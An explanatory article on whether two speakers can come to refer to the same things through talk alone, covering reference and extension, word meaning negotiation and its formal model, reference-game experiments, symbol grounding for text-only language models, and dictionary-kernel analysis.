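# Can two speakers come to mean the same things by talking alone, without pointing at the world?

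## Reference, definition and two speakers who differ over "swan"

Reference is the relation between a word and whatever it stands for. Two speakers who share a word ordinarily assume that it stands for the same things when either of them uses it, but they can be wrong. The usual remedy is to show an example. In some conversations nobody can do that, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether talk alone can then make the two speakers' words refer to the same things.

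Suppose Ann calls every large white water bird a swan, including white pelicans and the bigger farmyard geese, while Ben uses the word only for birds that zoologists put in the genus *Cygnus*. They may not notice the difference for years, because they use the word in the same way at a park pond where the only large white birds are mute swans. The difference may emerge only when Ann writes to Ben about a swan with a pouch under its bill.

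In a different case, Ann and Ben apply "swan" to the same white birds and both exclude pelicans, but Ann holds that swans are white by definition. Ben then tells her about the black swans in Australia. She can reply that those birds are not swans, however much they resemble them, or she can admit that her definition was wrong. Here the two speakers have agreed about every bird they have met and may disagree only about birds that neither has seen, whereas in the pelican case they differ over birds that either might meet on a walk.

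### Referents, extensions and definitions

A word's *referent* is the thing or things in the world that it stands for. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), the name "Barack Obama" refers to one particular man. Two expressions can share a referent and still differ in what they convey. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, uses the logician Gottlob Frege's example of "the evening star" and "the morning star". Both phrases refer to the planet Venus, but a person could understand them without knowing this.

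For a general word such as "swan", the corresponding notion is the *extension*, which is everything the word correctly applies to. The extension of Ben's "swan" is all the birds of six living species, including the black swan. In the pelican case, the extension of Ann's "swan" includes many other birds but not the black swan. Logicians usually treat an extension as a set with sharp boundaries, which is a considerable idealisation. For example, zoologists no longer count South America's coscoroba swan as a true swan, and ordinary English usage doesn't clearly settle whether it is one. Two expressions can also have the same extension but different meanings. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to exactly the same animals without meaning the same thing.

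Two speakers are in *semantic alignment* on a word when they use it to refer to the same things. (This is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human aims.) Ann and Ben could be in semantic alignment on "swan" even if Ann associates swans with a ballet and Ben associates them with a taxonomic key.

A *definition* explains a word using other words, for example "a cygnet is a young swan". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates stipulative definitions, which give a term a meaning without any commitment to how people used it before, from descriptive ones, which also aim to fit existing usage. Much of the black-swan case depends on which kind Ann is giving. If she is stipulating, no black bird in Australia can refute her, because she has chosen to use "swan" more narrowly than her neighbours do. If she is describing how English speakers use "swan", any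 mismatch with their usage counts against her.

A descriptive definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and, by a stricter standard, intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. One black swan is enough to make "swans are white" extensionally inadequate, and the mere possibility of one makes it intensionally inadequate. Both conclusions assume that the black bird counts as a swan, which Ann may deny.

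John Locke distinguished the idea that people attach to the name "gold" (a yellow, heavy, malleable body) from the hidden constitution on which those qualities depend. A lexicographer tries to define the idea by studying the word, while a chemist tries to define the constitution by studying gold. Ann and Ben could likewise settle the matter by studying usage or by studying birds. Conversation suits the study of usage well, since each can tell the other what he or she would call a swan. But it can contribute only testimony about the birds, and Ann must already understand Ben's words to take in his testimony.

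*Pointing*, or ostension, explains a word by showing an example of what it applies to. Suppose Ben points at a bird on the pond and says, "That is a swan." This is a less sure method than it looks, because he is pointing at one bird and the word has to cover all swans. If the bird is a mute swan, Ann will agree, because she also calls it a swan, and their disagreement will remain. To address it, Ben would do better to point at a pelican and shake his head.

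### What the speakers share besides words

How much a speaker can get across by describing depends on what both parties can see. Conversations fall into three situations in this respect.

In the easiest case, a speaker can point. In the encyclopedia's example, several dogs are in view, one of them is already the topic of conversation, and a person announces that this dog will be called "Freddie". The name now has a referent, and neither party needed a description that singles out Freddie among all dogs.

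Two speakers may also see the same scene but be unable to point, as when Ann and Ben watch the same live broadcast from a nature reserve and talk by telephone. They can exchange only words, but what they see can still help fix what those words refer to. Suppose someone looking at a bush gives the name "Charlie" to "the insect on that branch". If there are many insects on the branch, the description picks out nothing when applied to the world as a whole. But if all but one are too small to see, the name still has a referent because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experience presents the speaker with a restricted portion of the world and the description applies within that portion. This help is less reliable with two speakers. If Ben has sharper eyes than Ann and sees four insects where she sees one, her description works for her but fails for him, even though neither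 has misused a word.

In the hardest case, Ann and Ben share only words, because they are writing letters or talking by telephone and can't see the same things. Descriptions can still work well. The encyclopedia's entry on reference gives the example of two people who know two men named Boris, one a friend of theirs and the other a former British prime minister. When one of them says that Boris likes to party, the other asks which Boris, and the answer "the former Prime Minister of the U.K." clears up the confusion. Nobody had to point to either man, but the answer worked because both speakers already understood "Prime Minister" and "U.K." in the same way. If they had differed over one of those terms, they would have needed more words to sort it out. Much of the dispute is about whether speakers can go on making such repairs indefinitely without relying on anything outside language.

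### Agreement between speakers and contact with the world

It is easy to confuse two questions about Ann and Ben: whether they agree on what "swan" applies to, and whether the word, as they use it, refers to anything in the world. The second question is about *contact with the world*, meaning the link, whether through perception, action or history, that ties a word to its referent.

Eighteenth-century chemistry provides an example of two speakers who share a definition of a word that refers to nothing. Chemists who followed Johann Joachim Becher and Georg Ernst Stahl held that combustible bodies contain a fire-like element, phlogiston, and release it when they burn. Suppose two of these chemists in 1750 had learned the same version of the theory. They define "phlogiston" alike, apply it to the same processes and can correct each other's mistakes, so they agree by every test that conversation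 offers. But phlogiston does not exist. The gain in mass that accompanies combustion counted against the theory, and chemists abandoned it before the end of the century, after Antoine Lavoisier's experiments. The two chemists would have needed to weigh materials before and after burning to find this out, because comparing what they meant by the word could not have shown it.

Conversely, two speakers can each use a word that applies to real things and still not mean the same thing by it. In the pelican case, for example, Ann's "swan" and Ben's "swan" both apply to real birds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) described a case where the difference is much harder to detect. On a distant planet, Twin Earth, the inhabitants use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is not H2O. Visitors from either planet will at first suppose that the word has the same meaning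 on both. In Putnam's account, they learn of their mistake through a discovery about the liquids, not by talking about the word.

The two questions get mixed up partly because the technical term "grounding" is used for both. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that researchers in natural language processing use it for any linking of text to data or to something other than text, such as images, while in cognitive science it means the process by which two parties to a conversation establish what they both need to know for the conversation to succeed. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes the two as referential and communicative grounding and describes how they affect each other. Different speakers may connect the same expression to the world in different ways, because they perceive, know and classify things differently, so they have to work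 out a shared connection together. Otherwise, nothing guarantees that they mean the same thing. This is a fair description of Ann and Ben, who can use conversation to adjust their existing connections to each other. Where those connections came from, and whether conversation could ever give one to a speaker who had none, are separate questions.

### The text-only system

The doubt about contact is more serious for a *text-only system* than for Ann and Ben, who have both seen water birds. Such a system's training and input consist solely of text, with no images, sensors or body. The standard example is a large language model trained only on text. Schüle describes how such a model learns. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then receives the beginning of a passage, say "the cat sat on the", and predicts the next token, in this case "mat",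 by estimating how probable each possible continuation is. The probability of a whole sentence is the probability of "the", times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat", and so on to the end. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good.

This training produces a long list of numbers for each token, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar lists, so the point for "swan" should lie nearer to "goose" than to "invoice". Schüle notes that a single point has no meaning by itself and is informative only through its relations to the other points. Schüle concludes that the sentences of a purely text-based model do not correspond to an external reality, "at least not directly". Because the model lacks perception, it has no acquaintance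 with what someone means by "this chair" or "that chair".

Text can still be connected to swans indirectly. People who had seen swans wrote much of the text about them, and the birds presumably influenced the pattern of their words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad expressed the underlying worry in a question that *Trust in Language Grounding* (2022) quotes as the origin of the "symbol grounding problem": how could the interpretation of a system of symbols be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads"?

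Being limited to words during a conversation is different from having only ever had words. Two people on the telephone can exchange only words, but both have seen birds, and a correction such as "no, the ones with the long curved neck" can remind the hearer of birds he or she has seen. When Ben makes the same correction to a text-only system, only Ben has such experience to draw on, and when two text-only systems correct each other, neither does.

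The best-known models of late 2026 take images as well as text. Anthropic's *Intro to Claude* says that all of the company's current models do, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the strongest of those on general release as able to read detailed images and manipulate environments in robotics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists text and images as inputs. Ben could send any of these models a photograph of a pelican. The text-only system is therefore more useful as a test case than as a description of current products, because whatever it gets right about swans comes from words, whereas a person or an image-reading model may have relied on sight.

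### Four positions

Some hold that conversation is enough, because speakers who keep questioning, contrasting and correcting can come to use a word for the same things without anyone showing an example. Others, including Bertrand Russell, hold that words need a base learned outside language, because every chain of definitions eventually ends in words that only pointing or perception can explain. A third group, whose central figures are Putnam and Saul Kripke, holds that a word's referent depends on the community that uses the word and the history of that use, so a person who cannot tell a swan from a pelican may still refer to swans. The most sceptical position is that neither words nor pointing settles reference, because some other assignment of referents will always fit everything the speakers say and every gesture they make.

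## The case that conversation is enough, and how correction works

Ann and Ben differ over "swan" but agree about "neck", "leg", "white", "Australia" and several thousand other English words. People who think conversation is enough argue that a speaker can use all these other words to correct the one in dispute. If one of them turns out to be faulty too, the speaker can correct it in the same way, so nobody has to point at a swan. The argument needs a theory of meaning, because Ben can only give Ann more words about swans, and one might doubt that these are what give "swan" its meaning.

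### Meaning as inferential role

One theory that would remove the doubt locates a word's meaning in its *inferential role*, the pattern of inferences and associations that connects it to other words. Anyone who knows the word "cygnet" will infer from "that is a cygnet" that the animal is young, hatched from an egg and has swans for parents. According to the theory, knowing what "cygnet" means is mostly a matter of being ready to make such inferences. Conversation is well suited to passing them on. If Ben tells Ann that no swan has a pouch under its bill, she gains an inference that he already makes, and what she means by "swan" moves closer to what he means by it.

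In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend a version of this theory, which they call conceptual role. They were answering critics of language models, but most of their examples are about how people use words. People understand "justice" and "wit", although nobody can point to the referent of either. They also understand phrases for things that don't exist, such as "aphid-sized accordion", or can't exist, such as "perpetual motion machine". Many people can use the equation *force = mass × acceleration* without being able to say much about what forces or masses ultimately are. The equation relates its three terms to one another without defining any of them, and Piantadosi and Hill think that people who know a word mostly know relations of this kind.

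Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. Stamps are typically small pieces of printed paper, but people can imagine a country that makes them of clear glass, or sells and tracks them entirely online, and still recognise them as stamps. Hardly anyone had considered such cases when learning the word. According to Piantadosi and Hill, the new cases keep roughly the same role, in which a person pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on the meanings of "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and changes when they change. For example, once credit cards had become a form of payment, nobody needed to be told that they could buy stamps with one.

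The example shows that people don't learn a general word by surveying everything it applies to. It doesn't show that the word's extension is unimportant, since deciding that a glass stamp is a stamp means deciding what "stamp" applies to. Ann and Ben want a word that covers the same birds for both of them, including birds neither has met. Piantadosi and Hill hold that having the right relations among concepts "allows you to determine the reference". If that is true of "swan", two speakers who come to make the same inferences with the word will also come to refer to the same birds.

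It may be less true of "swan" than of "stamp". People invented stamps for a purpose, and whatever serves that purpose in the right way can count as one. But swans occur naturally, and a bird might fit everything Ann and Ben say about them and still belong to another genus. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this by treating reference as an optional aspect of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not for others. They also note that people revised what "water" referred to after discovering its chemical composition. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a stronger qualification, that even a theory of inferential role has to include some steps between language and the world, such as the step from seeing a cat to the sentence "this is a cat". That comes close to Russell's demand for a base outside language.

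The theory still has supporters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, lists it as one of three current replies to sceptics about models trained on text. The survey also cites a 2022 poll of natural language processing researchers, in which about half of the researchers thought text alone could be enough to give a model some real understanding of language.

### Trigger, indicator and response

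Ann and Ben still have to find out which inferences they don't share. When people openly discuss what a word means, linguists call it *word meaning negotiation*. *What do you mean by negotiation?* (Noble, Viloria and colleagues, 2021) describes its usual course, using a scheme that Evangeline Varonis and Susan Gass devised in 1985 for conversations between language learners. One person uses a word that another doesn't understand or objects to (the trigger). The other person makes the problem known (the indicator), and the first speaker acknowledges it, with or without an explanation (the response).

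Ben answers Ann's letter about the swan with a pouch by asking, "What do you mean by 'swan'?", and she replies that she means any big white water bird. Her first letter contains the trigger, his question is the indicator and her reply is the response. If Ben had taken the pouch for a joke, he would not have asked, and the same sentence would not have been a trigger. This is why Noble and colleagues say that one can identify a trigger only in retrospect. The speakers set the original topic aside during the negotiation. If a new misunderstanding arises during the explanation, they have to open a second negotiation inside the first.

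Myrendal (2015), in *Word Meaning Negotiation in Online Discussion Forum Communication*, examined 60 negotiations from three Swedish forums and found that they began in one of two ways, one of which was that a participant did not understand a word well enough. Larsson and Myrendal (2024), in *Not Just Semantics*, give the example of someone who announces that they are against sexism and invites questions. Somebody asks what "sexism" means here and is told it means that people are treated differently because of their gender.

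Other negotiations in Myrendal's collection began with a disagreement about what a word can or should mean. In one forum discussion that Larsson and Myrendal quote, participants argued over whether piercing a young child's ears is "child abuse". All of them knew what ear piercing involves. Those who called it abuse defined the term as inflicting pain that the child had not asked for, and their opponents denied that the case fitted. Each side was using the word to support a view about ear piercing. The pelican case is like the question about sexism, because Ben does not yet know what Ann means. The black-swan case is more like the quarrel over abuse, because Ann knows exactly which Australian birds Ben has in mind but refuses to call them swans.

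People negotiating what a word means use a fairly small number of methods. They offer full or partial definitions, give examples, and contrast the word with another one, as when Ben says that Ann's bird is more of a pelican than a swan. According to NeWMe, a research project led from the University of Gothenburg, they also appeal to outside authorities such as dictionaries.

### What the formal model keeps track of

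Noble and colleagues turned this description into a formal model, with which one can work out what two speakers have agreed on at any point and what follows for the disputed word. They represent a negotiation as a series of turns and record three things about each turn *i*:

⟨*sᵢ*, *Aᵢ*, *Rᵢ*⟩

Here *sᵢ* is the speaker in turn *i*, *Aᵢ* is the set of *anchors* the speaker introduces, and *Rᵢ* is the set of relations between anchors that the speaker publicly commits to in that turn. An anchor is an example or partial definition that speakers use to fix the meaning of the disputed word. The disputed word itself also counts as an anchor and belongs to *A₀*, the set for the opening turn.

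Once one speaker introduces an anchor, both can refer back to it, so the anchors available at turn *i* are all those introduced so far, *A₀* ∪ *A₁* ∪ … ∪ *Aᵢ*. An anchor is available as long as both speakers know which word or example they are talking about, even if they don't agree on what it means.

The model has two relations, "example" and "partial definition", which Noble and colleagues write as Exa and Def. Each carries a plus if the speaker asserts the relation, a minus if the speaker denies it, and a question mark if the speaker only raises the matter. When Ben says that a swan has a long neck, he commits himself to Def⁺(long neck, swan), and when he says that a pelican isn't a swan, to Exa⁻(pelican, swan). If Ann asks whether the black birds in Australia count as swans, she contributes Exa?(black swan, swan).

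Each speaker has a running record of commitments. The first speaker's record starts with the commitments of the opening turn, and everyone else's starts empty. Each turn changes only the speaker's record, which gains the new commitments and loses any older one with the same relation and pair of anchors but a different sign. So if Ann began with Exa⁺(pelican, swan) and later concedes the point, Exa⁻(pelican, swan) replaces it in her record.

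The common ground, what the two have established between them, is the set of relations on every speaker's record. It is written ⋂ₛ *R*ₛ,ᵢ, where *R*ₛ,ᵢ is the record of speaker *s* at turn *i*. Ben's remark about necks is on his record as soon as he makes it, but it becomes common ground only when Ann commits to it too. She can do so by *acceptance*, a sign that she has understood or agrees, and an "okay" may be enough. If she replies that plenty of swans have short necks, she puts Def⁻(long neck, swan) on her own record, and neither version is common ground.

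The last step calculates what the agreed relations do to the meaning of a word. Write ⟦*a*⟧ for the meaning that anchor *a* had before the negotiation, and Δ(*a*) for its meaning afterwards. If the common ground contains *n* relations that link anchors *b₁* to *bₙ* to *a*, then

Δ(*a*) = [*I*(*R₁*, *o₁*, Δ(*b₁*)) ∘ … ∘ *I*(*Rₙ*, *oₙ*, Δ(*bₙ*))](⟦*a*⟧)

In this formula, *I* turns each agreed relation, with its sign *o*, into an instruction for changing a meaning. There are four kinds, because the speakers may have agreed that something is an example, that it is not one, that a partial definition holds, or that it does not. Noble and colleagues take the instructions from earlier work by Larsson and Myrendal. The small circles mean that the instructions are carried out one after another, starting from the old meaning ⟦*a*⟧.

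The formula is recursive because the instruction about *b₁* uses Δ(*b₁*), the updated meaning of *b₁*. If Ann and Ben have also been negotiating "neck", one must work out what "neck" now means before applying the remark about necks to "swan". This fails if the agreed relations run in a circle. Suppose they defined a swan as a grown-up cygnet and a cygnet as a young swan. Updating "swan" would require the updated meaning of "cygnet", which would in turn require the updated meaning of "swan". Noble and colleagues therefore forbid circles in any speaker's commitments. They found none in the conversations they annotated.

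Without circles, the calculation has to stop at anchors that nobody has negotiated. For each anchor *b*, Δ(*b*) is just ⟦*b*⟧, the meaning the word had when the conversation started. The model leaves out how the word got that meaning. Noble and colleagues point out that ⟦*b*⟧ may differ between speakers, since people can be wrong about what they have in common. Ann and Ben could then accept the same relations and still end up with different meanings for "swan".

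### The swan correction in numbers

Suppose Ann wants to work out which of six kinds of bird Ben calls swans: the mute swan, the whooper swan, the black swan, the snow goose, the greylag goose and the egret. Ben's word may or may not apply to each kind, so it has 2⁶ = 64 possible extensions. Ann sets her own usage aside and listens to what Ben tells her.

| What Ben tells Ann | Relation | What it settles | Extensions left |
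|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 64 |
| A swan's neck is at least as long as its body | Def⁺(long neck, swan) | Both geese are out | 16 |
| Swans don't have long legs | Def⁻(long legs, swan) | The egret is out | 8 |
| The black ones in Australia are swans | Exa⁺(black swan, swan) | The black swan is in | 4 |
| "Yes", when she asks about the orange-billed birds on the park pond | Exa⁺(mute swan, swan) | The mute swan is in | 2 |
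| "Yes", when she asks about the yellow-billed winter visitors | Exa⁺(whooper swan, swan) | The whooper swan is in | 1 |

Each bird that Ben settles halves the number of possibilities, and the remark about necks settles two birds at once. But his partial definitions only exclude birds. The black swan has a long neck and short legs, but after the first two remarks Ann still can't tell whether Ben calls it a swan, because he may have further requirements, such as being white. She needs an example to find out. But examples alone would be impractical for a realistic list, because there are roughly 11,000 species of bird. A single remark about necks excludes most of them.

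The exercise depends on Ann understanding every word except "swan". Suppose she also misunderstands "neck" and uses it for the whole front of a bird, from the bill back to the wings. In that sense, a goose's "neck" is about as long as the rest of the bird, so Ben's first remark rules out none of the 64 possibilities. His four later remarks reduce these to 32, 16, 8 and finally 4. Ann now has the egret and the three swans right, but she can't tell whether Ben also calls one or both of the geese swans. The misunderstanding does not show up in the formal model, where Def⁺(long neck, swan) is common ground because Ben asserted it and Ann sincerely accepted it.

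Ann and Ben may discover the problem when Ann writes about a flock of small white swans with black wingtips. Ben recognises these as snow geese and objects that their necks are too short. Ann thinks their necks are long enough and asks what he means by "neck", and he explains that he means only the part between the head and the shoulders. Once she accepts this, the meaning of "neck" changes first. The old remark about necks then excludes both geese, which leaves one extension for "swan". The correction of "swan" therefore depended on a correction of "neck", which in turn depended on Ann understanding "head" and "shoulders" as Ben does. If she had not, they would have needed another correction.

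Whether such a chain ends depends on how much the speakers share. Suppose every explanation contains five words that matter, and Ann has an independent 2% chance of misunderstanding each one. Each explanation then requires 0.1 further explanations on average, and the whole repair takes about 1.1, so she will usually need only the first. At 30%, each explanation requires 1.5 more on average, and about two in three repairs would never end if the language had an unlimited supply of words. In a real language, they would return to words already in dispute. At the dividing line of 20%, each explanation creates on average as many misunderstandings as it resolves. Any two adult speakers of English are presumably well below that for everyday words, which is why it seems natural to say that talk can always sort things out.

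The assumption of independence is too optimistic, however. Noble and colleagues remark that speakers who differ over one word may well differ over related words, which are the ones people use to explain it. Someone who is wrong about "swan" is more likely than other people to be wrong about "goose". Two chemists who differ over "acid" may also differ over "base" and "salt", and they can't explain "acid" for long without using those terms. The relevant figure is the share of words within the disputed topic that the speakers differ over, and it could be well above 20% even if they agree about nearly everything else.

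### Negotiations on Twitter, on Reddit and in speech

To see how people negotiate meaning in practice, Noble and colleagues searched Twitter for replies containing "what do you mean by" or a variant of it. They found 1,783 in 24 hours in May 2021. Two days later, only 671 of these (38%) had drawn at least one reply. In one of their examples, somebody offers to bet that the footballer Lionel Messi has scored fewer than five "long range" goals, and another user advises defining "long range" first. This is a dispute about the term's extension, since the distance at which a goal counts as long range could decide who wins the bet.

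The researchers drew 150 threads at random from those with a reply, and annotators marked the triggers, anchors, relations and signs of acceptance in them. The annotators agreed in 71% of cases on whether a thread was a negotiation about meaning, which gives a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This was hard to judge partly because people often ask "what do you mean by" rhetorically. Agreement was better on which relations a participant had proposed in a given turn (0.69) and somewhat lower on whether the next speaker had accepted or rejected them (0.59). The disagreement about acceptance matters for the model because a relation becomes common ground only when it is accepted, and trained readers who could see the whole thread could not always tell whether it had been.

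Some of the disagreement arose because readers needed knowledge that the words did not supply. To follow one thread about Indian politics, a reader had to know that "Congress" was a political party and what role talk of conspiracy plays there. The original annotators did not know this and interpreted the exchange differently, while an annotator familiar with Indian political discussion on social media could make sense of it. The study tested how reliably people can recognise the parts of a negotiation, not whether its participants used the disputed word in the same way afterwards.

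The largest collection of word meaning negotiations so far is the NeWMe corpus, described in *Le corpus NeWMe* (Garí Soler, Myrendal and colleagues, 2026). *Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2025) gives its make-up. The corpus draws on American telephone calls, the British National Corpus (conversations, interviews and lectures) and ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. It contains 404 complete negotiations and 203 attempts that nobody took up, about a third of the total.

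Most negotiations arise from non-understanding in the spoken material and from disagreement in the online debates. For a preliminary count, Larsson and Myrendal searched the spoken part of the British National Corpus for phrases such as "what do you mean by". Among the 2,857 passages this returned, they found 121 negotiations that began with non-understanding and 6 that began with disagreement. Only 2 attempts went unanswered. In the portion of NeWMe that Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel set aside for testing their software, 23 of the 24 disagreements came from Reddit.

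The difference may have more to do with debate than with typing. People go to ChangeMyView to argue, which people on the phone or at lunch mostly don't do. Friends who write letters about birds might behave more like the speakers in the British National Corpus. The search phrases also affect the counts, because they catch people who openly question a word but miss those who silently work out a strange usage.

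Conversation may be enough when a speaker doesn't understand a word and only needs an explanation. Myrendal (2025), in *Repair of claimed non-understanding of word meaning in online discussion forum interaction*, found that forum users typically repair the problem in a short sequence and return to their topic, although some refuse to take part. But a disagreement about a word's meaning can persist even after a perfect explanation. In the ear-piercing discussion, each side could have listed the acts that the other would call abuse, and neither would have given up its own list. They would then have learned each other's extension of the word without reaching semantic alignment, which would require one side to change how it uses the word or both to choose new terms.

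In the preprint *The NeWMe Corpus*, annotators separated negotiations over what a word can mean in general from those over what somebody meant by it on a particular occasion. Ben can settle what Ann meant by "swan" in her letter, and even look for the pelican she saw, while still thinking she should have called it something else.

### Partners with pictures in front of them

Laboratory studies let researchers check whether the partners ended up with the same referent, which the online collections do not. In a well-known example, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark's *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), pairs of people had to match pictures of common objects. In one exchange, which Noble reproduces in *Words that Work* (2026), one partner referred to "a docksider", and the other asked whether that was a kind of dog. The first explained that it was a leather shoe, "kinda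 preppy pennyloafer", and the second accepted this. From then on the pair called it the pennyloafer.

The exchange has the same parts as a word meaning negotiation: a trigger, two questions that indicate trouble, and a response with a partial definition that the other person accepts. It took only a few seconds, and nobody pointed. But the explanation only had to distinguish one picture from the others the partners could see. The pair established which picture was meant without settling what "docksider" or "pennyloafer" applies to in general, which the task didn't require. A docksider is ordinarily a laced boat shoe and a penny loafer is a slip-on, so anyone who took the two words to be interchangeable would mix up the two kinds in a shoe shop.

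*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) had earlier studied the same kind of success with figures that have no ordinary names. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part, with an opaque screen separating the partners in each pair. Both partners had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, which are black silhouettes built from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put the matching cards in that order by talking. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times in about 25 minutes, with a new order each time.

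In the first round the directors used an average of 41 words per figure, and in the sixth only 8. The number of turns they took per figure fell from 3.7 to about 1. One director first described a figure as looking like a person ice skating, "except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the last round said only "the ice skater". The students put the figures in the wrong place only 2% of the time.

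Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening by a process of presentation and acceptance. The director presents a description, and the matcher either accepts it, often just by letting the conversation move on, or shows that it isn't good enough. If it isn't, one of them repairs, expands or replaces it, and the new version also needs acceptance. One director described a person who seemed to be carrying something that stuck out to the left. The matcher asked whether this was "the guy that's pointing to the left", the director agreed, and in the next round he used her description instead of his own. The share of figures that needed only a simple description and an "okay" rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the last.

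Having fewer figures left to confuse does not fully explain why descriptions got shorter. It did matter in the first round, where the directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position and the last card hardly needed describing. But in the sixth round, where the cards ran out just as fast, the decline was only 0.4 words per position, because the directors already had a description that their partner had accepted. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) later found the same pattern and cites several other studies that did. One of its pairs needed 54 words for a figure at first, 11 in the third round and 4 in the sixth.

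These partners could not point, but each had an identical set of cards, and both knew it. They were like Ann and Ben watching the same broadcast while talking by telephone. A description had to pick out one figure from twelve, and the matcher could check it against every card before replying. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also say that they are concerned with what a speaker refers to on an occasion, not with what a phrase refers to in the language. "The ice skater" became a label for one silhouette. The task did not test whether a pair who had agreed on that label would also agree about which new silhouettes to call ice skaters, which is a question about the phrase's extension.

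A typed version of the game gives a better idea of how much the talking contributed. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, analysed 83 pairs who played six rounds online by chat, with the same twelve figures each time. Different pairs settled on quite different labels for the same figure. In the first round, 75% of the matchers wrote at least one message, often a question, and in the last round 4% did. The directors shortened a description more after the matcher had chosen correctly than after a mistake, so they were responding to evidence that they had been understood.

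Much of that evidence did not come from the matchers' messages. In the first round, matchers who wrote something chose the wrong figure in 20% of cases and those who stayed silent in 23%. The difference is small, although matchers may have written mainly when a figure was hard. The computer also gave both players feedback that was very close to pointing, because after every choice it showed the director which figure the matcher had clicked and showed the matcher which one the director had meant.

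## The case that words need a base learned outside language

Ben could explain "swan" to Ann only because she already understood most of the words he used, and Noble and colleagues' model does not explain how those words got their meanings. People who think conversation is not enough argue from this gap that, however long two speakers go on explaining, some of the words they use must have got their meanings in another way.

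### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters the learner doesn't understand. Harnad thinks this would be difficult but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers do something similar, helped by knowing what people tend to write about and counting how often each sign occurs. Harnad considers the task impossible for someone with no first language, and he adds in a note that access to all of Chinese literature would not help.

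Harnad's remedy begins with the senses. To recognise horses, a person needs some internal detector for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. People mostly build such detectors by guessing and finding out whether they were right. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can then learn the word "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes", and could identify a zebra at first sight. *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025) makes the same point about poisonous mushrooms. A forager can discover the warning signs by sorting and tasting, or can hear from someone else that a red cap or stem means poison.

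Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, calls these two routes direct and indirect grounding. The indirect route works only if the learner already knows what the defining words refer to, either from experience or from earlier definitions that go back to experience. If this is right, Ann can learn a lot about swans from letters, but a text-only system can't learn what "swan" refers to, however many letters it is given.

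### Finding the smallest base

A learner who knows none of the words in a dictionary can't start, but one who knows some of them may be able to work out all the others from their definitions. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, tried to find the smallest number of words such a learner would need to know. They turned each dictionary into a directed graph, in which every word is a point and an arrow runs to it from each word in its definition. They ignored grammatical words such as "not" and "with".

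A dictionary of ten words is enough to see how the method works.

| Word | Definition | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| large | not small | small |
| small | not large | large |
| bird | anything with feathers | feather |
| feather | what is on a bird | bird |
| water | what is in a lake or a pond | lake, pond |
| lake | something large with water in it | large, water |
| pond | a small lake | small, lake |
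| swan | a large bird on a lake | large, bird, lake |
| duck | a small bird on a pond | small, bird, pond |
| cygnet | a small swan | small, swan |

The first step is to remove words that don't help define any others. "Duck" and "cygnet" go first. "Swan" helped define only "cygnet", so it goes next. "Pond" has to stay because it occurs in the definition of "water". Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call what remains the Kernel, which has seven words here.

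The Kernel contains four circles of definitions. "Large" and "small" define each other, as do "bird" and "feather", and "water" and "lake". The fourth circle runs from "water" to "lake" to "pond" and back to "water". A learner who knows no word in a circle cannot learn any of them from definitions alone, because each is defined using another word in the circle. If the learner knows at least one word in every circle, there is always some unknown word whose definition contains only known words, so the learner can continue until no unknown words are left. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) gives the proof. The smallest base is therefore the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every circle, which graph theorists call a minimum feedback vertex set.

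In the toy dictionary this set has three words, such as "large", "bird" and "water". From these, the learner can work out "small", "feather" and "lake", then "pond" and "swan", and finally "duck" and "cygnet". The set can't be smaller, because it needs a word from each of the three two-word circles, and no two of these circles share a word. "Pond" could not replace "water", since "water" and "lake" would still depend on each other. But "lake" could replace "water", "small" could replace "large", and "feather" could replace "bird", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 smallest bases.

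Real dictionaries are much harder to analyse, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every graph. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found exact solutions for two learners' dictionaries and, after several days of computing, nearly optimal solutions for two larger dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest base found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 (1.5%) |
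| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (1.3%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (1.5%) |

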